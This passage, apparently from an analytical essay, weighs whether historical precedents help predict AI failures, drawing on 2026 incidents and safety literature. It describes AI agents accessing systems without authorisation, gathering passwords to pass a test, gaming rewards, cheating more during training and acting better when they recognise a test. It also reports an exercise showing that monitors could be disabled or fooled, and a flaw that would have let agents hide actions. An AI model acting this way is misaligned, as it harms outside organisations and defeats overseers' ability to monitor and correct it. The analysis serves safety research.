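| Externalities | OpenAI's agents carried out unauthorised activity affecting outside organisations | OpenAI also bore costs and delays | Harm to the whole world |
| Knowing collective gambles | Companies keep building while some insiders warn of extinction | OpenAI stopped when its safeguards failed | A developer that goes ahead expecting disaster |
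| Selection for deception | Models behave better when they recognise a test | Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open | A hidden aim that survives repeated inspections |
| Entrenchment | Users' protests brought GPT-4o back | OpenAI later removed it | A system known to be dangerous that nobody dares switch off |
| Value drift | Cheating increased during training | OpenAI could trace some of the causes | Drift over many generations of models |

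Of the failure modes, proxy gaming has the strongest evidence in AI systems, because researchers have watched it happen and can explain how training reinforces it. The match for collective gambles is much looser, since a company that keeps building despite insiders' warnings may disagree with them.

The evidence for externalities as a failure mode is stronger than Miller's essay suggests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's research. Trout and colleagues add that existing insurance policies cover most of the risk from AI agents without mentioning it, so insurers aren't charging for it. When insurers notice, some exclude AI from their policies, which leaves businesses to carry the risk.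 This gap is real, although many contributors to their report work in insurance and would benefit from a market for AI cover.

Two of the failure modes lack direct evidence for their central claims. No AI system has caused suffering in the way Miller describes, and none has taken lasting control of anything important. The July agents gained access, but OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to take it back.

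Evaluators have studied one part of a takeover: whether a system could escape monitoring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. In October METR and Redwood reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

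The 2026 incidents have the same selection problem as the historical ones, because we know only about those that somebody noticed and reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, which would produce better data than we have for hired armies.

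### Does the theory deserve the credit?

Even if everyone agreed that the July incident confirmed Miller's warnings about proxies and power-seeking, the credit might belong to people who had made the same predictions without his precedents. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that a trained system could develop its own aim and behave well during training to avoid correction.

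Miller cites both. In eight of his thirteen chapters, he cites earlier work, most of it about AI, when he describes the danger in general terms. He then pairs the danger with precedents, so he didn't discover most of the failure modes by studying history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gave a similar list three months before Miller did. That list is organised around the causes of AI risk and includes deception, power-seeking, gaming of objectives, races, growing dependence on AI and vast suffering. The paper uses the Black Death and the 1918 flu to illustrate how severe a catastrophe can be, not to predict how AI will fail.

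A correct prediction may be only weak evidence that the precedents improved the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who knew only the theory gave a 90 percent chance that a leading model would cheat on an important test in 2026, while someone who had also read Miller gave it 95 percent. If a model cheats, the likelihood ratio favoring the second forecast is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, where 1 would be no evidence at all. A low ratio seems right because OpenAI says all current leading language models game their rewards, and researchers had known about the problem for a decade.

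Some of the theory did draw on history, however. Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy when he formulated the idea behind his law. Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to explain how a system can end up with aims that differ from the objective that shaped it. Past cases therefore deserve some credit, but it belongs to the few that theorists analysed closely and gives little support to collecting a hundred.

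The evidence also supports some parts of the theory better than others. Agents that gathered passwords to pass a test behaved much as Omohundro expected. But the same agents described their deception openly in their reasoning, which Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive system would not do if it knew that people could read that reasoning. The "sacrificial" agents fit neither the theory nor the historical cases well. They gave up their own attempts in order to help the group, whereas most of Miller's mercenaries rebelled for pay, land or power. Omohundro could answer that self-protection is only a means to a goal, but that wouldn't explain why the agents shared a goal that none of their separate tasks had given them.

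### Where a precedent did better

A precedent adds evidence of its own only if it predicts something that the theory leaves open. The best candidate in Miller's essay is the entry on Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories. In April 2013 large cracks appeared in it, and an engineer declared it unsafe. The shops and banks on the lower floors closed, but factory managers with deadlines to meet ordered their workers back inside. The building collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. Miller predicted that AI companies would likewise treat strange behaviour and near misses as "tolerable cracks in the wall".

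Similarly, according to OpenAI's report, staff saw forbidden internet access in May, and in June they investigated an alert and let the test continue. Omohundro's argument is about the goals of AI systems, so it couldn't have been used to predict how the people on call would respond. Their response also provides some of the evidence missing from Barkett and colleagues' argument that AI companies are coming to accept warning signs, as NASA did before Challenger.

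The two cases match only in part. The factory managers knew that an engineer had called the building unsafe, whereas OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI also took the damaged service offline on 5 July, changed its security and reported the flaw to the service's developer. That looks more like an inadequate repair than a decision to tolerate a known danger. To tell which it was, Barkett and colleagues would need records of what the staff thought in May and June, months that METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover.

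### What precedents are still for

Historical cases of proxy gaming now serve mostly as illustrations. A developer who wants to know when a model cheats can learn more by varying the task and running it again than by studying another historical case. Historical cases remain more useful for questions where AI systems haven't existed long enough for anyone to observe the answer.

Historical precedents can also suggest remedies. After the Hugging Face attack, one LessWrong reader objected to the limits OpenAI had placed on the outside investigation and asked for the kind of access American investigators get after a plane crash. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They also describe a project that pooled records of malpractice claims and turned them into medical guidelines, which helped reduce deaths.

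The Janissaries served the Ottoman sultans for generations before they became a threat, and an AI system might similarly behave well until people had depended on it for years. The tests that OpenAI and METR ran in 2026 were also too short to detect this. The longest warning period in the Hugging Face incident was a matter of weeks, and developers replace most models within a year or two.
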